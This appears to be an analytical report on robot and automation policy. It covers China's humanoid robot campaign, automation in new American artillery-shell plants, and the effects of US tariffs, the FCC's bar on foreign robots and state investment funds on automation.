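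The IFR expects industrial robots with fewer joints to remain the main machines for fast, precise manufacturing, and doesn't expect factories to widely adopt humanoids as helpers in the near or medium term. So humanoids, the most conspicuous part of China's robot policy, add the least to its automation today. The state may be gaining experience that could matter a great deal if the software improves.

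### How much of the motive is rivalry

MIIT's own account of the campaign, in China Electronics News's *Real-World Training Takes Humanoid Robots from "Usable" to "Useful"* (2026), gives only industrial reasons: robots lack data and reliability, firms can't afford to experiment alone, and shared workplaces avoid duplication. Neither this account nor the notice mentions a foreign competitor or the armed forces. This omission is only weak evidence about motives, since officials implementing a program have little reason to discuss grand strategy and are unlikely to announce a military purpose in a public notice.

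The Five-Year Plan is more openly competitive. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to DigiChina, quotes its call to "win the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". Triolo finds the plan more driven by security than the previous one, which predates Washington's sweeping controls on chip exports. But this language covers AI and technology in general, and it doesn't show that China will install more factory robots than it would have without a rival.

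The rivalry is clearest in China's push for domestically made robot parts. Chinese robot makers depend on the American company Nvidia for chips and development software. MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that precise robots need. American export controls haven't focused on robot chips so far, but MERICS thinks that could change as the chips become more powerful.

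The campaign addresses this by requiring provinces and state firms to encourage other robot makers to adopt an operating system, simulation platform or key component once a workplace has proved it. Wei Kai, who heads AI research at a state think tank for the telecoms industry, told Economic Information Daily that the orders would speed the switch to Chinese motors, gears and sensors. Even without rivals, a country might want its own suppliers for jobs and profits, but fear of being cut off gives Beijing a reason to accept worse or more expensive parts in the meantime. Rivalry therefore better explains whose robots China installs than how many it installs.

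The military motive is harder to judge. Under its military-civil fusion strategy, China tries to share technology and industrial capacity between civilian companies and the armed forces. It has long supported military robotics, and MERICS expects robot firms to find it increasingly difficult to avoid ties to the military or the police, though many try. SASAC's firms also include the country's main weapons makers, so a robot proven on a battery line could move to an ammunition line without a separate program. The campaign's published documents don't call for this.

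China's government promotes robots at least as much for economic growth as for security. President Xi Jinping wants AI to serve the "real economy", and Wei gave his October figures at a briefing on how technology could boost commerce. China also wants robots because its workforce is shrinking.

The risk of unemployment gives Beijing a reason to automate more slowly. MERICS cites estimates that robots could replace at least 70% of China's manufacturing jobs. About 17% of young people are out of work, and nearly 300 million migrant workers have little protection if they lose their jobs. In August 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, published an article urging people to think of AI as "empowerment" and not "substitution". The new Five-Year Plan also pays more attention to jobs lost to AI. Beijing is still pressing ahead with automation. Fear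 of falling behind a rival could explain this, but so could an expectation that automation will make the country richer.

Officials also worry that China has too many robot makers. More than 140 firms make humanoids, and many are losing money in a price war. An NDRC representative has warned that the crowded market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. Local governments' ambitions add to the problem. One Beijing development zone aims to mass-produce 100,000 embodied AI robots, as many as MIIT expects the whole country to make this year. In the June notice, officials told provinces not to crowd into the same kinds of workplace, and MERICS thinks the new standards committee may end up reducing the number of makers.

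The NDRC describes the excess in robot making as waste, which suggests that outproducing a rival is not the government's main priority. If it were, the government might tolerate the excess, because spare factories and surplus firms are a form of surge capacity.

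## Automation in new American ammunition plants

American officials decided to pay for surge capacity after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine most needed 155 mm shells, which are steel cylinders packed with TNT that a howitzer can fire about ten miles. Its gunners were firing about 8,000 a day, according to *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* (White, 2026). At that rate, a month of American production, about 14,400 shells, would have lasted less than two days. The Army aimed to make 100,000 a month by October 2025. It spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025, as Vandiver (2026) reported in the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, and some of that money went into highly automated plants.

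The adversary in this case was Russia rather than China, and war creates more urgency than peacetime rivalry. If urgency speeds up automation, the effect should appear in these ammunition plants.

### From steel bar to finished round

Making a shell takes two kinds of factory. A metal parts plant forges the hollow steel body, and a "load, assemble and pack" plant fills it with explosive, fits the remaining components and boxes it for shipment.

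The Army's century-old metal parts plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, which General Dynamics runs, occupies brick buildings where railway workers once repaired steam locomotives. The process there, as described in TIME's *Inside the U.S. Army Plant Making Artillery Shells for Ukraine* and by Hansen (2020), in *Scranton Army Ammunition Plant Manufactures and Ships Large-Caliber Ammunition Metal Parts*, takes about three days:

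1. Robotic saws cut steel rods into foot-long blocks called billets, and a furnace heats them for an hour to about 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit.
2. Robot arms move each billet between three stations that pierce, stretch and press it into a tube about three feet long. This takes 90 seconds.
3. The tube cools on a conveyor for four hours. Inspectors check its dimensions before and after.
4. Machines shave about 30 pounds of steel from the tube. Another reheats the tip to 1,500 degrees in 15 seconds, according to U.S. Central Command's *Nosing Process at Scranton Army Ammunition Plant* (2024), and a press shapes it into a nose.
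5. Furnaces harden the shell, machines finish it to within thousandths of an inch, and an automatic line rotates it on a hook while painting it.

Trucks then take the bodies to a loading plant in Iowa, ten hours away.

Machines already do the hottest and heaviest handling at an old plant. Workers keep them running, inspect the shells and set up the line for new products. In earlier upgrades, a new saw reduced the number of operators needed, and faster changes of the forging dies cut the labor of switching products from 18–24 hours to 2–4 hours.

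### Output against the goal

By October 2024 the Army could make an estimated 40,000 shells a month, according to Army Times' *US Army ups ammo output with new 155mm loading, packing plant*. In March 2026, five months after the deadline for reaching 100,000, the Pentagon's inspector general put the figure at 36,000. The two figures may not count exactly the same thing, but output had stopped growing or fallen. The Army's own announcements are a poor guide to output. In August 2025, Urbaniak wrote for the Army in *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production* that output had nearly quadrupled since 2022, which would mean more than 50,000 a month.

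The shortage is in shell bodies. The table gives the inspector general's figures for each metal parts plant, as Breaking Defense reported in *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

| Metal parts plant | Planned bodies per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
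| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The two Pennsylvania plants, in Scranton and Wilkes-Barre, account for all of the 36,000. Wilkes-Barre is the only plant that has met its target. Mesquite accounts for 30,000 of the shortfall of 55,000 shell bodies, and Scranton for another 20,000 because it has had trouble upgrading its equipment. In 2026, Scranton was making no more than Hansen said one of its lines could make in 2020. TIME reported in early 2023 that the two Pennsylvania plants had received more than $420 million for a new building, equipment and better automation.

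Shell loading has gone better. A plant in Camden, Arkansas, opened in April 2025 with two lines that should fill 50,000 shells a month at full output. Another in Parsons, Kansas, opened a year later with a planned output of 12,000 a month and a $36 million investment from the Army, according to Chambers (2026), in *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. With these plants and a modernized one in Iowa, the Army expects to be able to load 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. But automating loading won't produce more finished shells while there are too few shell bodies to fill.

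### What went wrong at Mesquite

In late 2022, General Dynamics proposed production lines from Repkon, a Turkish company that had never held a Pentagon contract, instead of copying the Scranton plant. Repkon's method, flow-forming, adds a step in which a machine spins the steel at high speed and squeezes it to the required length. The same equipment was supposed to make shells of several sizes, and one line was already available.

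That line was designed for the M107, an older shell made of a different steel from the M795 the Army wanted. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) quotes ammunition officials who called the plan "high-risk, high-reward" and expected adapting the line to be faster than ordering new equipment. The Army bought three lines without seeing one run from start to finish, and Congress relaxed the rules on competitive bidding for work related to Ukraine.

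*Army opens new munitions facility* (Olay, 2024) reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman promoted the plant's "high levels of automation" when it opened in May 2024. In ProPublica's *Fiasco in the Factory* (2026), former workers said that oil-soaked robot arms caught fire while moving hot steel, and that arms swung into other machines and dropped billets on the floor. They also said that the presses misshaped nearly every shell and that safety gates failed to stop machines when people came near. General Dynamics says the article "fundamentally mischaracterizes" what happened, without naming an error. The inspector general separately found that the plant had made no acceptable part by March 2026. The inspector general's report put the plant's cost at $469 million, and the Army has since put it at $533 million.

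The Army stopped work on two of the lines in August 2025 and lifted the order in April 2026. General Dynamics will spend $200 million of its own money, according to Bloomberg's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026). It is replacing most of the Repkon equipment with traditional machines like Scranton's, and has hired Deterrence, a three-year-old startup, to add AI software. The company expects to start production in 2027, with two lines making 20,000 bodies a month, mainly for foreign buyers.

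The forming process was unproven on this steel, and nobody tested a complete line before ordering three. The robots were probably not the root of the problem, since Scranton's robot arms do much the same job. Urgency made the Army willing to pay for new machines, but it also led the Army to skip checks that a commercial buyer would probably have insisted on. The older approach was also risky, as Scranton's stalled upgrade shows.

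### Why makers automate

General Dynamics automated its Camden plant mainly for speed. The company had never loaded this kind of shell, and Army staff told it they needed output quickly. Corey Schaefer, a contract specialist, told Urbaniak that the company responded with automation. The plant opened two years after construction began, and a contracting officer who toured it saw "very few operators".

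A shell has to match its drawings to within thousandths of an inch. Automation and digital tracking at Camden will also make quality more uniform, according to the U.S. Army's *Army opens modern projectile loading facility to expand 155 mm artillery production* (2025).

Safety matters because loading puts workers near explosives and forging puts them near steel hot enough to cause serious injury. An official at the Iowa plant said in the U.S. Army's *Nine global media outlets take tours at two JMC subordinate installations* that one purpose of its modernization was higher safety standards. But automation can also create dangers, as at Mesquite.

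Saving money on wages, the usual commercial motive for automation, barely appears in the Army's accounts, but Camden should need few workers. Defense and Munitions, a trade magazine, reports a $110 million investment and 185 new jobs, so at full output each worker would load about 270 shells a month. Scranton had roughly 300 employees and a contract for 11,040 shell bodies a month in early 2023, or about 37 each. Forging and machining a body takes much more work than filling one, so the difference between the plants is not a fair measure of what automation adds. The Iowa loading plant would be a fairer comparison, but the Army's accounts of Camden include no staffing figure for it.

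Scarce skilled labor is the main reason for automating the production of submarine parts. The Navy is paying $900 million to Hadrian, a young company that builds automated machine shops. Defense One's *Navy bets $900M on automated factories to boost submarine production* (2026) describes the contract as a way around the labor shortage. The contract covers the one-off engineering costs of three plants, the first of which opened in Cherokee, Alabama, in March 2026. Hadrian's founder, Chris Power, wants that plant to be about 80% automated and simple enough to train new workers in 30 days or less, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

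Hadrian still expects the plant to employ up to 1,000 people. Its machines are meant to reduce the years of training workers need more than the number of workers, which matters in a town of about 1,000 people. The plant is too new to judge. The company started hiring there in September and aims to have more than 100 employees by the end of the year (Everett, 2026, *Hadrian starts hiring at the Shoals submarine plant*). Full production is one to two years away.

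### Anduril's factory without robots

Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, came to the opposite conclusion about speed. Its Arsenal-1 factory near Columbus, Ohio, builds the Fury, an uncrewed jet that the Air Force may buy to fly alongside piloted fighters. In its early plans for the site, Anduril emphasized automation and simple designs, according to FlightGlobal. But when production began in March 2026, about 30 workers were moving aircraft through 22 workstations with almost no robots.

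John Malone, who runs production of Anduril's Fury aircraft, used to work at Tesla. In Breaking Defense's *As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1* (2026), he recalls that Tesla tried to automate everything for its Model 3, nearly wrecked the production ramp-up, and ended up building cars in a tent. He would rather have workers build the first aircraft by hand and see which jobs are worth automating. Possible candidates are painting the aircraft and moving them between stations.

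Anduril made the aircraft easy to build instead. The airframe is aluminum rather than titanium, the engine comes from a business jet, and the designers avoided castings and forgings, which are hard to make. The company says 94% of the components are commercially available. It plans to build 50 aircraft a year at first and reach 150 by adding shifts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril's New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026). Drone makers in Ukraine also rely heavily on hand assembly.

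Anduril presented its first Ohio-built Fury in July, about when it had promised, according to WYSU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026). One aircraft is far fewer than 50 a year, and the company had already built some in California. So far the factory has raised capacity by hiring and simplifying, not by automating.

### One buyer, uneven orders

A machine pays for itself only if it is kept in use, and the US Army is by far the largest American customer for 155 mm shells. Altman reports that US stocks have lost more than 3.6 million rounds since the war began, most of them sent to Ukraine. At 100,000 a month, the plants could replace them in about three years. Training, testing and foreign sales together used only about 7,000 a month over the same period. Demand may stay well above that, because Ukraine still needs shells and the Army could decide to hold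 larger stocks, but a firm can't count on it.

A shorter production run makes each shell more expensive. At full output, Camden's $110 million comes to $18 a round if spread over ten years and $61 if spread over three. The $469 million for Mesquite's forging lines would have come to $130 a shell over ten years and $434 over three if they had worked as planned. These figures leave out interest, which makes the early years cost more. A manufacturer can lay off workers when orders stop, as General Dynamics did with most of its staff at Mesquite, but it can't recover what it spent on a forge.

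The American ammunition industry has shrunk before. The United States had 86 military ammunition plants when the Army took over Scranton in 1951, and five government-owned ones by 2023. Priorities are already shifting again. The war with Iran has used up other munitions, and a former Army official told ProPublica in June that "everything now is about interceptors, missiles." In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon has no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*). That leaves firms little basis for deciding whether to buy a machine that will last ten years.

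Infrequent orders also affect the design of weapons. In testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an Anduril executive argued that officials who rarely get to order a new weapon add every requirement they can think of. The executive said the resulting weapons are so complicated that only scarce specialists can build them, largely by hand. Anduril benefits from this argument because it sells simpler weapons, but its factory shows how much a weapon's design affects the work needed to build it.

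Makers also face little competition that would push them to automate. By 2022 General Dynamics was the only American maker of 155 mm shell bodies, after buying a small firm that the Army had brought in as a second supplier, so no domestic rival could win the Army's business with cheaper machines. The company also lost little by failing at Mesquite, because the Army has awarded the same unit $2.5 billion in other contracts since work stopped there.

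Uneven demand from a single buyer discourages firms from automating at their own expense, though a government can overcome this by paying up front. Two cases roughly fit this pattern. The Army paid for the robots at Mesquite, while Anduril has put about $1 billion into Arsenal-1 without knowing how many aircraft the Air Force will buy, and has installed few robots. The difference may be partly due to the products, because shell production is easier to automate than jet production.

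Hadrian fits less well, because private investors have put in more than the Navy has. They contributed $1.5 billion to the Alabama plant, according to American Machinist's *Hadrian Opens Alabama Sub Plant*, and in August Hadrian (2026) announced another $1.37 billion in equity for the company. But Hadrian also makes parts for rockets and satellites, so it can survive a fall in orders for any one weapon. Private investors have more reason to fund automation that can switch between products than a line that makes only shells.

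A government might also want machines because orders are uneven. Workers who lose their jobs find others, but a government can keep an idle line for the next war if somebody maintains it and a few people remember how to run it. The Army will soon have spare loading capacity of this kind. It will be able to fill 140,000 shell bodies a month but will get only about 100,000, some of them from Canada, even if Mesquite makes its 20,000, the other three plants reach their targets and new suppliers add the 9,000 that the Army wants from them by the end of 2028. The capacity to fill another 40,000 would help in a crisis only if somebody could supply more bodies.

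## Tariffs, reshoring and American robot policy

The Army paid for its automated ammunition lines, but a government can also push firms to automate by making imports expensive or unreliable. Firms that then produce in the United States have to pay American wages, and robots may be the only way to keep their costs down.

### When a returning factory needs robots

Reshoring means moving production back to the home country. Friend-shoring means moving production from a rival country to a friendly one, for example from China to Mexico. Import substitution means replacing imports with domestic goods, even if their makers never produced abroad. Friend-shoring gives firms little reason to automate if wages in the friendly country are low too.

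Suppose an American firm makes pump housings abroad with 100 workers who each cost $10,000 a year. It spends $1 million a year on wages and $500,000 on shipping. In the United States, 100 workers would cost $60,000 each, or $6 million a year. An automated American plant would need only 15 workers, at $900,000 a year, but also $6 million of machines. Spread over five years, with $200,000 a year for upkeep, the machines would cost $1.4 million a year. Automating the foreign plant wouldn't save money, because wages there are so low.

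The firm could also move to a friendly country where workers cost $15,000 each and shipping costs $300,000. Materials cost $3 million a year everywhere. The table leaves them out, but the firm pays the tariff on them as well as on wages, so a 25% tariff adds $1 million to the cost of staying where it is.

| Yearly cost, $ million | No tariff | 25% on the first country | 25% on all countries | 25% on all countries and on machines |
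|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, by hand | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Friendly country, by hand | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| United States, by hand | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| United States, automated | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Cheapest choice | Stay | Friendly country | Return and automate | Stay |

A tariff on one country only moves a firm's production to another foreign country. If the tariff covers every country the firm might move to, the firm brings production back to the United States, where 15 workers and a set of robots replace 100 foreign workers. This increases automation, because people would otherwise have done the work abroad. If the United States also puts a tariff on the robots, the firm stays where it was.

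The firm also has to believe the tariff will last. If a later president dropped it after two years, a firm that had returned would be $2 million worse off over five years than one that had stayed abroad. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, argues that the current administration has stalled reshoring in this way, by repeatedly imposing and lifting tariffs without clear reasons.

### What economists have measured

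Uncertainty about trade may itself lead firms to automate. *Reshoring, Automation, and Labor Markets Under Trade Uncertainty* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2024) models three effects. Buyers switch to domestic parts, so domestic makers need more capacity. Households save more as a precaution, which lowers interest rates and makes robots cheaper to finance. Firms unsure about the future may also put off buying robots, but in the model the first two effects outweigh this one.

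They then looked at 12 American manufacturing industries from 2004 to 2018, using this equation for each industry and year:

ln *R* = *a* × (*m* × ln *U*) + *b* × ln(1 + *t*) + industry effect + year effect

*R* is the number of robots per 1,000 workers in an industry, and *t* is the average tariff on the industry's imports. *U* is an index of trade uncertainty that Federal Reserve economists and their co-authors built by counting newspaper articles. The index is the same for every industry, so Firooz and colleagues multiplied it by *m*, the value of an industry's imported parts and materials as a share of its output in 2004. The industry and year effects remove lasting differences between industries and anything that affected all industries equally. A positive *a* means that import-dependent industries added more robots than others when uncertainty rose.

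Firooz and colleagues estimated *a* at 5.25 with a standard error of 1.37, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. An increase of one standard deviation in an industry's exposure goes with 3.6 times as many robots per worker. Part of that standard deviation comes from permanent differences between industries, so few industries would ever experience such an increase. The sample also includes an industry that at one point had about one robot per 700,000 workers, so a few purchases there would have multiplied the figure many times. Firooz and colleagues advise caution because the sample is small.

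Their estimate for tariffs is much less informative. They put *b* at 18 with a standard error of 85, so the data can't show whether higher tariffs raised or lowered robot use. They also count any fall in an industry's share of imported inputs as reshoring, although such a fall is closer to import substitution.

The same economists extended the data to 2022 in the San Francisco Fed's *Will Trade Uncertainty Boost Automation?* (2025). Industries more exposed to uncertainty again cut imports and increased robot use more than other industries did, while employment changed by about the same amount in both groups. Some of the estimates were imprecise. The results also only compare industries with one another, and earlier research found that trade uncertainty lowers investment across the economy, so exposed industries could gain robots relative to the rest while the country as a whole bought fewer.

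The index reached a record in April 2025, after the period the data cover. American robot installations grew about as fast as the world's that year, while those of Japan, South Korea and Germany fell. This fits the theory, but one year of figures is not enough to separate the effect of trade policy from other influences on orders.

Automation can also cause reshoring. In *Robots, Reshoring, and the Lot of Low-Skilled Workers*, Krenz, Prettner and Strulik estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers raises reshoring by 2.5%. Firms that already plan to reshore might also buy robots for that purpose. To separate this from the effect of robots on reshoring, the economists predicted each country's robot numbers from those in countries with a similar mix of industries.

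They also found that tariffs increase reshoring, which brings jobs and higher pay to highly skilled workers but not to low-skilled ones. But in their theory, as the World Economic Forum's *Industrial robots are bringing jobs back home, but not for low-skilled workers* (2019) explains, improving robots lead firms to return whatever the tariff. So some of the factories that return after a tariff would have come back anyway, and the tariff didn't add their robots. The National Law Review lists other commercial reasons why firms returned before 2025, such as faster delivery and smaller inventories.

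Faber and colleagues (2023), as summarized by Firooz and colleagues, provide the most direct support for the mechanism. They found that when uncertainty rose in developing countries, firms moved production back to rich countries, but only where the technology to automate it was available.

### A national strategy on hold

American robot makers have asked the White House for a national robotics strategy to counter China. Their proposals, according to Semafor, include direct federal support, tariffs and a ban on Chinese robots. Some want tariffs only on finished robots, presumably because they buy foreign parts themselves. Evan Beard, who runs the robot maker Standard Bots, wants a ban, or else tariffs on the whole supply chain in proportion to the subsidies a product has received.

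Chinese competition has mostly yet to arrive. Beard said he didn't think his company had ever competed against a Chinese robot. The makers fear a repeat of what happened with drones, when the Chinese company DJI took nearly 80% of the American market before Washington reacted. Daniel Diez of Agility, which makes humanoids, argued that tariffs stop working once there are no domestic products to buy instead. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the analyst Selina Xu were less worried, arguing that American firms could win through better software.

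The administration held back at first. President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Beijing, and one robotics executive told Semafor that the government had paused all policy steps aimed at China until then. The war with Iran then delayed the summit. The executive also said that nobody in the administration was in charge of robotics, and that humanoid robots had no import code of their own, so Trump couldn't have put a tariff on Chinese ones immediately. Members of Congress have proposed bills to set up a robotics commission and to ban Chinese robots. The administration delayed a strategy for competing with China in order to improve relations with it, which suggests that robots were not among its top priorities.

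### The bar on foreign mobile robots

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, robot dogs and the wheeled robots that carry goods around warehouses. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone can sell them in the United States. Robot arms fixed to a factory floor are exempt, as the IFR notes, so most of the machines in its count of industrial robots are unaffected.

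The FCC (2026) acted on the instructions of national security agencies, which feared relying on foreign suppliers and feared that foreign powers could use the robots to spy on Americans or could control the robots remotely. The agencies applied the bar to every foreign country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes China as its widely understood target. Models that already had approval can stay on sale.

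According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot counts as foreign-made unless it is built in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, rising to 75% in 2029. Parts from allies count as foreign, so a robot assembled in Ohio from Japanese gears and German motors could fail this test. If a robot fails, its maker can ask the Department of War for an exemption, but has to say how many people it will hire, how much factory space it will add and how much it will invest in the United States.

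The bar on foreign robots, meant to protect the country, soon put at risk the production of chips, which are among the goods Washington most wants to make at home. Intel could keep the automated guided vehicles that move materials around its American plants, but it feared they would stop receiving updates, according to Hess's *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban* (2026). The FCC had exempted software fixes but not hardware changes. On 22 October it gave Intel a one-year waiver to avoid disrupting American chipmaking, according to Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026). EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026) reports that the waiver covers servicing and specified modifications.

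Exemptions have since become more common. On 20 November the FCC exempted 71 companies that make drones, routers, robots or power inverters, according to RYT9's *US Clears 71 Firms to Import Technology Equipment* (2026). In return, the companies promised to invest $4.4 billion and create 4,700 jobs. That is about $940,000 per job, compared with roughly $600,000 at the Camden ammunition plant, so the new factories should be highly automated if the firms keep their promises. The trade barrier may therefore produce additional automation, although firms sometimes promise investments they had already planned.

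### The Section 232 finding

The FCC's bar doesn't cover most factory equipment, but a Commerce Department investigation into robots and industrial machinery, opened in September 2025, does. It covered robots, machine tools, presses, industrial furnaces and laser cutters, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The investigation falls under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Commerce has 270 days to investigate and report, and the president then has 90 days to decide, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

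Trump signed the resulting proclamation on 28 October 2026, two months later than the law allows for both steps combined. He found that imports of these machines threaten national security because American companies don't make enough of them to meet defense needs. The country uses them to build aircraft, ships and munitions, and he also cited cybersecurity risks in parts from unnamed foreign entities, according to *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (Stan, 2026).

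The president set no tariffs, and none have followed. Instead he told the commerce secretary and the trade representative to negotiate with whichever trading partners they choose and to report within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, he could impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or start a program to encourage investment in American production. It was the third time in about three months that he had chosen talks after such an investigation, according to the Taiwanese site yam News (2026). Ifeng points out that waiting also put off any price rises until after the midterm elections. Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis said the proclamation shows where policy is heading but should not be read as a tariff on robots today.

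### Who would pay for a barrier

The United States imports most types of the robots and machinery it uses, as the White House said when it announced the finding. A tariff meant to build up an American robot industry would therefore raise the price of automation for every other American factory. Critics made this objection during the investigation, and the last column of the pump-housing example illustrates it. Firms in that example returned to the United States only because machines were cheap enough to replace workers.

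Fixed industrial machinery already carries a temporarily reduced duty of 15%, which Trump set in April 2026 as part of his tariffs on metals, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. That duty would add $180,000 a year to the cost of the machines in the example, and the firm would gain only $20,000 a year by returning. A real factory would be less sensitive to the duty, because part of the cost of an automated line is American engineers' work. The administration seems to accept the objection in principle. When it cut the duty on farm equipment and some other goods in June, it cited those goods' role in "productive economic activity", as MedTech Dive reported.

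Supporters of barriers expect domestic supply to make up for the higher prices eventually. The robot makers FANUC, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have announced investments to expand production in the United States. But Robert Little, who used to lead robotics strategy at the components maker Novanta, told reporters that the country lacks suppliers of sensors, motors and precision gears. A robot factory that has to import these parts saves little if they carry the same tariff as finished robots.

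The machine tools that make the parts are scarce too. According to Sun's *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (2026), the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it bought in 2025. American output would have to grow by 63% to 83% to replace those imports. Sun found no American company that makes precision grinders, or the grinders that cut small gears, in volume. Until one does, a tariff on machine tools makes it more expensive to set up the industry it is supposed to protect.

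In a version of Firooz and colleagues' model where firms need imported parts to automate, trade uncertainty still leads to more robots, and imports of those parts rise. But they modeled less predictable trade, not more expensive parts, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of a robot tariff that everyone expects to last.

Washington could also exempt its allies. In a comment to the Section 232 investigation, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a Washington think tank, attributed the American trade deficit in industrial robots mainly to decades of specialization by allies, above all Japan, Germany and South Korea. There is a precedent for giving them lower rates. The tariff on forklifts, bulldozers and similar equipment is generally 25%, but 15% for imports from countries with a qualifying trade deal, according to Weaver, in *Trump Administration Modifies Section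 232 Tariffs*.

A full exemption would keep most imported robots cheap, but it would also leave American robot makers facing the Japanese and German competitors that already dominate their market. The barrier would mainly affect Chinese robots, which Beard says his company has yet to encounter. It might still prevent a repeat of what happened with drones, but it would do little to speed up automation now, because a factory choosing between a worker and a Japanese robot would face the same prices as before.

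Paying for new production would avoid this trade-off. Trump could choose the investment program on his list of options, or the direct support that robot makers have asked for, and increase the supply of American robots without making foreign ones more expensive. But the government would have to fund either one, whereas a tariff raises revenue.

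## State and private money compared

Governments that pay for automation directly tend to announce large sums, and it is hard to tell how much automation the money will buy. China's national guidance fund, which began operating in December 2025, is an example. A guidance fund is a state fund that invests in industries the government favors and tries to attract private investors. Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) gave the fund's size as the central government's contribution. The IFR's *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025) used a figure ten times as large, which is the amount officials hope to raise over 20 years, mostly from other investors.

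Governments also announce money long before they spend it. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $50 billion for chipmaking, but by March 2026 the Commerce Department had finalized only $29.5 billion in awards, according to CIO Dive. Some totals cover every industry a government favors, and robots are a small part of them. A grant costs the state its full value, while a loan may be repaid with interest and a stake in a company may be sold at a profit.

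### Additional spending

Even money that a government really spends may change little. Additional spending is spending that would not have happened without the state:

additional spending = state money + private money crowded in − private money crowded out

Suppose a robot maker is about to raise 100 million yuan from private investors when a state fund offers it 30 million. If the private investors still put in their 100 million, the additional spending is 30 million. If the state's backing also persuades nervous investors to add another 50 million, which is called crowding in, the additional spending rises to 80 million. But if the founders accept the state's money and raise only 70 million privately, so that they can keep more of their company, the state has crowded out private investment and the additional spending is zero.

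China's trial rules for government investment funds, published in January 2026, direct the funds to avoid crowding out private capital. The national fund's design has the same aim. *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) reports that the fund's sub-funds must put at least 70% of their money into young companies, which find it hardest to raise money elsewhere. The national fund's regional funds cannot be the largest investor in a sub-fund.

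Local officials and fund managers have other incentives, though. The State Council, China's cabinet, has issued guidance meant to stop local governments from using funds to lure companies away from their neighbors. A robot maker that moves from one province to the next adds nothing to the national total. The guidance is also meant to make managers take more risk, because those who fear losses will pick firms that private investors already want.

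Those firms have had plenty of money. Chinese embodied AI companies raised about 46 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and the top 20 took 70% of it, according to TMTPost's *With 46 Billion Yuan Pouring into China's Embodied Intelligence Sector in YTD2026* (2026). State money probably makes the least difference to the top 20, though it may matter more now that private investors have grown cautious. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Investment Cools in Fourth Quarter* counted 25 funding rounds above 1 billion yuan in the first half of the year, or about four a month, but only two between the start of October and mid-November.

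Claims about how much private investment state money attracts deserve suspicion. A witness told a congressional committee that the CHIPS Act had drawn in over $500 billion of private investment, about 17 times the final awards. But some of the chip plants in that total would have gone ahead anyway, given how much firms are spending on AI.

### What 1 trillion yuan comes to

The 1 trillion yuan guidance fund will invest for ten years and sell its stakes over the next ten, according to *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025). It could therefore invest up to 100 billion yuan a year in the first decade, and should get money back in the second. Spread evenly over all 20 years, the fund's 1 trillion yuan is 50 billion a year, or about $7 billion.

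Robotics will receive only part of this. The fund's first preliminary agreements covered chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces, aerospace, AI and future energy, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). The article also mentions other strategic sectors but doesn't name robotics. If robotics got an equal share with those seven, it would receive 12.5 billion yuan a year, or about $1.8 billion. The central government's tenth of that would be less than $200 million, though local governments and state firms will also contribute public money.

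The fund also has to raise most of the 1 trillion yuan. The three regional funds registered capital of 29.6, 47.1 and 45.05 billion yuan, or about 122 billion in total, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025). (China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) put them at over 50 billion each, and Ouyang, in the same newspaper, reported over 50 billion in total, but neither matches the registered figures.) Officials expect to set up more than 600 sub-funds with an average size of at most 1 billion yuan. Six hundred sub-funds averaging 1 billion would hold 600 billion, so reaching 1 trillion would take many more of them, or would require counting money invested alongside them.

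Each layer also makes the money take longer to reach a company. In the first quarter of 2026, Shanghai's three big industry funds committed 8.2 billion yuan, of which 8 billion went to other funds and only 0.2 billion directly to projects, according to GMT8 Press' *In the first quarter, the accumulated investment decisions* (2026).

### The $400 billion claim

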